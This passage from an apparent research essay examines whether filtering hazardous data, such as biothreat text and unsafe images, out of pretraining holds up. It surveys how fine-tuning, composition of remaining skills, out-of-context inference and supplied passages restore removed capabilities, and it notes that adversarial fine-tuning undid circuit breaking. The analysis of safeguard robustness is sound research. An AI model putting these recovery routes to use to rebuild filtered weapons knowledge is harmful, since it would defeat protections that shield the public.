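The token counts differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is more than model size or subject can plausibly explain. Much of the difference probably comes from how the experiments tested recovery. A hundred thousand tokens is about 70,000 words, or a dozen or so journal articles, which is too little to teach anyone medicine. But a few articles are enough to teach a filtered model the layout and phrasing of scientific papers, which lowers its loss on such papers without teaching it much medicine. The unfiltered model in that experiment had trained on educational web pages, so the filtered model can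 match its loss by knowing the format better, even though it knows less medicine.

The protein study avoids this problem because its unfiltered models had trained on viral sequences from the same database as the test. O'Brien and colleagues avoid it by scoring answers to questions. Both results are therefore better guides to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore knowledge, and both suggest hundreds of millions of tokens or more for a whole subject.

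The studies also appear to disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover filtered knowledge with fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Part of the disagreement comes from how much pretraining data the models received. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so even a constant number of fine-tuning tokens would be a smaller share for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Still, their larger protein models needed more fine-tuning tokens in absolute terms, at least up to 650 million parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models did not.

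If a much larger model, with 500 billion parameters, also needed a billion tokens, recovery would take about 3,000 exaFLOPs, or roughly $10,000 at the same prices. The cost could be several times higher if the number of tokens needed keeps rising with model size. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it would remain very small compared with the cost of pretraining one.

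### Is data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks in that study would cost about $50 in computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good training text may be the harder part of recovering filtered knowledge. They infer from the $200,000 cost of building WMDP that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert time. Truly hazardous material should be even harder to assemble than proxy knowledge. If so, data would cost hundreds of times as much as compute. The threshold rule also supports this view, since it measures how hard recovery is by the number of examples needed.

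This obstacle may be smaller than it seems. The $200,000 also paid for the benchmark's questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. For viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data is already public, and their estimate excludes the cost of finding it. The cost also has to be paid only once, because if one capable group restores a model and posts the new weights, everyone else can download them.

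Someone who has gathered enough documents to teach a model a hazardous method already has the information in them, so the fine-tuned model adds only help in understanding and applying it. That help may matter a great deal to a novice and very little to an expert, but a novice is also the least able to judge which documents to include. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into such a dataset changes the effect of fine-tuning on it, and none of these experiments tested this by varying the quality of the data.

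If lack of data is the obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge, it makes sense to restrict access to the data as well as filter it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents their filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their model weights nor the withheld sequences. They see some promise in controlling access to the most dangerous viral data, because their 650-million-parameter models predicted a viral family's proteins mainly from that family's data and learned little about the family from others.

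## Can a model work out what was removed from what was left in?

Fine-tuning restores a filtered skill by supplying the missing material. A model might also gain the skill without that material, by inferring it from subjects that remain in the training data. The skill-frequency formulas exclude this possibility because they assume that skills are independent. That assumption roughly holds for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, but the subjects in scientific text are more closely connected.

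Connections between skills can shorten the delay a filter causes if a model combines skills it already has into the missing one. They can also lengthen the delay if the filter removes a basic skill that others depend on.

### Combinations that no document contains

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that larger models become competent at combinations of skills that never appeared together in training. They imagine a very large collection of short texts, each of which takes a fixed number of skills, $k$, to understand, drawn at random from a list of basic skills. For example, to understand a sentence about a council that refuses a protest permit, a reader may need to work out whom "they" refers to, follow cause and effect, and know what a permit is. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on comprehension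 questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that need both.

The theory does not describe how training works. It takes the scaling laws as given and assumes that mistakes on comprehension questions fall in step with the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above its floor. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the excess loss, so they also halve the mistakes. The result for pairs of skills then takes three steps:

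1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share $\theta$ of texts. Because each text needs a random mix of skills, the mistakes can pile up on a few skills but not on most of them. A counting argument gives an upper limit on the error rate for most skills.
2. Join the texts two by two. A joined text contains a mistake if either half does, so at most $2\theta$ of the joined texts contain one. Each joined text needs $2k$ skills, which form $k$ random pairs.
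3. Scale the model up until $\theta$ halves. Joined texts now contain mistakes no more often than single texts did before, and each involves $k$ random pairs instead of $k$ random skills. The limit that applied to single skills therefore applies to pairs.

Another tenfold increase in parameters and data extends the same limit to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of texts and each text uses eight skills. The formula implies that at least 80% of single skills have an error rate of at most about 17%. For the same share of skill pairs, the limit is about 31%, and for groups of four skills it is about 56%. After the tenfold increase, the limit for pairs falls to 17%. These are worst-case limits, and real models may do better.

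Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 basic skills and a model that becomes good at single skills after 10 billion training tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would handle most groups of eight skills well. There are about $10^{32}$ such groups, so the corpus can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

This matters for a filter that targets documents for the topics they combine. Suppose a developer removes every document that applies ordinary laboratory planning to a certain virus, but keeps documents about planning and documents about the virus. No documents on the combination remain, so the skill-frequency formulas predict that the model never learns it. But on Arora and Goyal's account, a typical pair of skills becomes reliable at about a hundred times the compute that made the single skills reliable, whatever the filter removed. If the combination would otherwise have become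 reliable at the same compute as the single skills, a filter with 90% recall already delays it almost that much (84-fold with $\alpha = 0.083$), so raising recall further would gain little.

The theory does not establish that this would happen with any particular hazard. Its guarantee covers most combinations of skills, so a hazardous one could be an exception. The guarantee also holds only for texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, in which skills mix at random. A filter deliberately removes certain mixtures, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

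Arora and Goyal's analysis also implies that models learn combinations of frequent skills before combinations that include a rare one. A developer may therefore delay a hazardous capability more by making one of its component skills rare in the training data than by removing documents that combine common skills.

### Skills that must come first

Removing the data that teaches one skill can also delay other skills that depend on it. In the theory behind *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a network can begin to learn a skill only after it has learned that skill's prerequisites. One experiment used 32 tasks, each combining its own parity puzzle with a puzzle shared across tasks. On one task, the loss fell partway when the network solved the task's own puzzle. The loss then stayed level until the network solved the shared puzzle, and then fell sharply again.

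Suppose a basic skill takes 10 days of training to learn, and a method that builds on it takes another 40. A filter that removes 99% of the documents about the basic skill, and none about the method, increases the 10 days to 1,000. The model then learns the method after 1,040 days instead of 50. However, the filter also delays every harmless skill that depends on the same basic skill.

The delay could end sooner if the model learns the method without the missing skill. In the same study, networks learned most advanced tasks directly, without first learning the basic ones, when the advanced tasks were five times as frequent. Filtering out the basic skill raises this ratio, and if documents about the basic skill and the method are equally common at first, a filter with 80% recall on the basic skill makes the method five times as frequent. If learning the method directly took 200 days in the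 example above, the filter would add 150 days instead of 990.

Networks do not always combine what they have learned, however. The same team trained small transformers on 300 examples to write numbers as English words. A ten-layer model got 85% of a broad set of test numbers right, but only 62% of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The training examples gave little evidence of how to handle those zeros, and the model often failed to infer how from the rest.

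### Wikipedia without biology

An experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* allows a rough estimate of how much a model learns about a removed subject from neighbouring ones. The team trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the topic that Wikipedia's classifier scored highest, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens.

A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

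The team converted each model's loss on test articles into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 95% less compute, a 20-fold compute slowdown. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
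| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

An unfiltered model needs 5% of the full compute to predict biology articles as well as the weakly filtered model does, and 4% to match the strictly filtered one. By this measure, the adjacent articles account for about one percentage point, or a fifth of the weakly filtered model's 5%. This estimate is very uncertain because both figures are rounded, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to two points.

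Fine-tuning also suggests that the adjacent articles that the weak filter left in help a model learn biology slightly faster. The team trained the filtered models further on half biology and half other text until they matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million biology tokens, about 8% fewer than the 92 million the strictly filtered model needed.

Even this small contribution may not come from inference. Because each article had a single label, an article about a disease might be labeled medicine but contain several paragraphs of biology. The strict filter removed those paragraphs along with the medicine, so part of the gap comes from biology that the weak filter missed. But the strictly filtered model was also trained on more general text, which may have helped it predict the ordinary words in biology articles and made the gap look smaller.

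The 4% that remains after strict filtering is not necessarily biology either, because predicting a biology article also requires grammar and common vocabulary, which a model can learn from articles about history or geography.

The strict filter improved removal only slightly, but it raised the penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment, which the developer wanted to keep, from 7% to 67%. The weak filter removed no articles on these three subjects, so its 7% penalty shows that learning one subject helps the model somewhat with related ones.

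Gradient masking, the paper's method, avoids some of this trade-off. It steers a subject into a reserved part of the network, and the developer sets that part's parameters to zero after training. Masking removed more biology than either filter. Experiments on another dataset suggest this is because unlabelled text about the target subject also tends to change mostly the reserved part. Masking did less harm to the adjacent subjects than the strict filter, but it resisted fine-tuning no better, at 92 million tokens.

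A biothreat filter leaves a model more closely related text to draw on than these filters did. It may remove documents about dangerous viruses but keep most of cell biology, genetics and medicine. The Wikipedia models were also too small for useful tests of dangerous capabilities, and a larger model may make better use of related subjects. The small gap between the two filters is therefore weak evidence about frontier models.

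### Unsafe images from safe ones

Image generators provide a clearer case of a model producing something its developers had removed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on almost eight million images made by other AI systems. A safety classifier had labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in categories including violence, sexual content, hate, weapons, self-harm and disasters.

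The team trained one version on all the images and another without the unsafe ones, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to produce unsafe images. The classifier classed 20.6% of the first version's images as unsafe and 16.6% of the second's, so removing every image labelled unsafe cut the unsafe output by only about a fifth. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of each version's images were classed as unsafe.

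Unsafe images that the classifier had missed could explain this result, so the researchers built a stricter dataset. They kept an image only if the original classifier and three additional ones all judged it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, and the rate fell to 13.6%. In the original filtered dataset, a majority of the three additional classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images, which Friedrich and colleagues consider far too few to account for the output.

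They also checked whether the synthetic images were to blame by training a version on about 1.5 million real web images that the first classifier had judged safe. That version produced more unsafe images, at 23.1%, so the effect is probably not limited to synthetic images, although real images differ from synthetic ones in many ways besides their source.

Model size made almost no difference to the share of unsafe images after filtering, which was 16.3% for a generator with 3.6 billion parameters and 16.6% for the smaller one. If the ability to combine safe elements grows with scale, a threefold increase in model size was too small to show it.

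Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the remaining unsafe output to the generator's ability to compose unsafe scenes from individually safe images. They infer this mainly by ruling out other explanations, but they only partly rule out the text encoder as a source. The encoder is a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers, and the team used an existing one without retraining it. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, so the filtered system still had some knowledge of unsafe subjects from outside its image data. But removing the direction in the original encoder's output that the team associated with unsafe content did not lower the rate.

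Further training on safe data also undid much of the benefit of filtering. Fine-tuning the filtered generator on attractive images that all four classifiers had judged safe raised its unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest the generator had become more capable and realistic in general. A developer who tests a filtered model only before post-training could miss this kind of increase.

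The study also found that the leftover examples' share of the data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images and the same number of training steps, the rate was 20.6% when the dataset had eight million images and 26.2% when it had one million. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share of 0.6% hardly changed the rate. Souly and colleagues found the opposite in their poisoning experiments. One possible reason is that an image generator learns to reproduce the mix of its training data, while a poisoned language model only has to learn one rule.

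These results apply only partly to weapons knowledge. An image generator can combine a familiar weapon and a familiar person in a scene it has never seen, but a model cannot work out the result of a laboratory measurement by combining familiar elements.

### Inferring facts from scattered clues

A language model might still infer a missing fact from clues spread over many documents. For example, the distance from an unnamed city to one known city leaves many possibilities, but its distances to several known cities are enough to identify it. A filter that removed every document naming the city would leave those distances in the training data.

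In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested inference of this kind. They fine-tuned language models on five tasks in which the training examples contained information about something hidden but did not state it. Afterwards, the models could name what was hidden and use it to answer new kinds of questions, without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning worked in some cases where putting the training examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests the ability improves as models become more capable.

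Later experiments found related effects. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In another of their experiments, cited in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in other contexts as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts from earlier training to interpret new training examples.

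All these experiments make inference easier than it would be after filtering. Fine-tuning concentrates the clues, whereas in a pretraining corpus they would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. The hidden answer was often something already covered in the model's pretraining data, such as a risky attitude or a period of history, so the model only had to identify which one fitted the examples. A filtered model would have to piece together a hazardous fact that was absent from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues call for more realistic tasks related to safety and for closer study of model size. Without results at several sizes, researchers cannot estimate how much inference would shorten the delay that filtering provides.

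Some facts also can't be inferred from the remaining text, such as the random birth dates in Gu and colleagues' invented biographies. A laboratory result that no known principle predicts is almost as arbitrary, while one that follows from well-known chemistry is much easier to recover from permitted text.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model doesn't need to infer the missing facts if someone gives them to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an "open-book" version of a biothreat exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions for them from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the WMDP collection. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it.

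In the closed-book version, a model was given only the question, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the open-book version, it was also given a passage containing the answer, and both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it when a passage supplied it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passages, but no longer did so after adversarial fine-tuning.

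The test's questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had the abstract, so it shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in text it is given. Gaps in background knowledge might matter more in harder work, such as comparing ten papers, noticing that two of them disagree and planning a project from the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that giving the model a search tool provides limited extra help in such cases, since a person could use the tool to find the same passages without the model. This is a good reply when the person knows what to look for and can understand the result, but it is weaker when the model chooses the searches, reads the documents and explains them to a novice.

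Even if filtering greatly delays when a model learns easily found facts from pretraining, it may add little delay in practice. A model with a search tool can look them up as soon as it can search competently. Filtering offers more protection when the relevant documents are scarce, restricted or hard to recognise.

### Which hazards depend on rare facts?

Filtering should work best against hazards that depend on precise facts a model cannot easily deduce or look up. Biological weapons are the main candidate, and the experiments on biothreat text support filtering, at least for the factual knowledge involved. But a real project may also require other abilities, such as using tools, which a model can learn from harmless work.

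Other hazards depend mostly on general skills. Fraud and manipulation require fluent writing and an understanding of people, which a model learns from a large part of any corpus. Finding flaws in software requires programming knowledge, which developers want their models to have. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that understands code well might find new ones.

Reinforcement learning can then strengthen such a skill without any documents about it. The model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. This works well when a computer can easily check the result, as is often true of software. Checking a biological procedure usually takes a laboratory, so practice is a poorer substitute for documents in biology. Post-training has contributed increasingly to recent gains, which suggests that this way of strengthening skills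 is becoming more important.

This division between facts and skills is inferred from how models learn, and the experiments from 2026 test it only indirectly. The image study gives it some support. Nudity and sexual content in the generator's output rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to that share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas the hatefulness of a scene depends on context.

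The amount of material removed also did not reliably predict the effect. The largest group of unsafe training images, at 37.5%, included weapons, but weapons accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points by which unsafe images raised the output. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images and accounted for 1.8 points.

The experiment on writing numbers in words shows how a model can learn a procedure that its data hardly cover. The team wrote a short program for the task, trained a separate network to follow its steps, and used that network's internal signals as an additional training target for the transformer. Accuracy on numbers with zeros in the middle rose from 62% to 89%. The method differs from reinforcement learning, but both use a training signal to supply what the documents lack. Permitted data can have a similar effect. Measurements from non-viral proteins partly restored the filtered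 protein model's abilities on viral ones.

Many hazardous tasks require both facts and skills, and an open-book test on a whole task could help a developer tell which a model lacks. A model that fails even with all the relevant documents in its prompt lacks a skill. If it succeeds with the documents but fails without them, it lacks the facts, and the delay from filtering depends on how hard those facts are to obtain.
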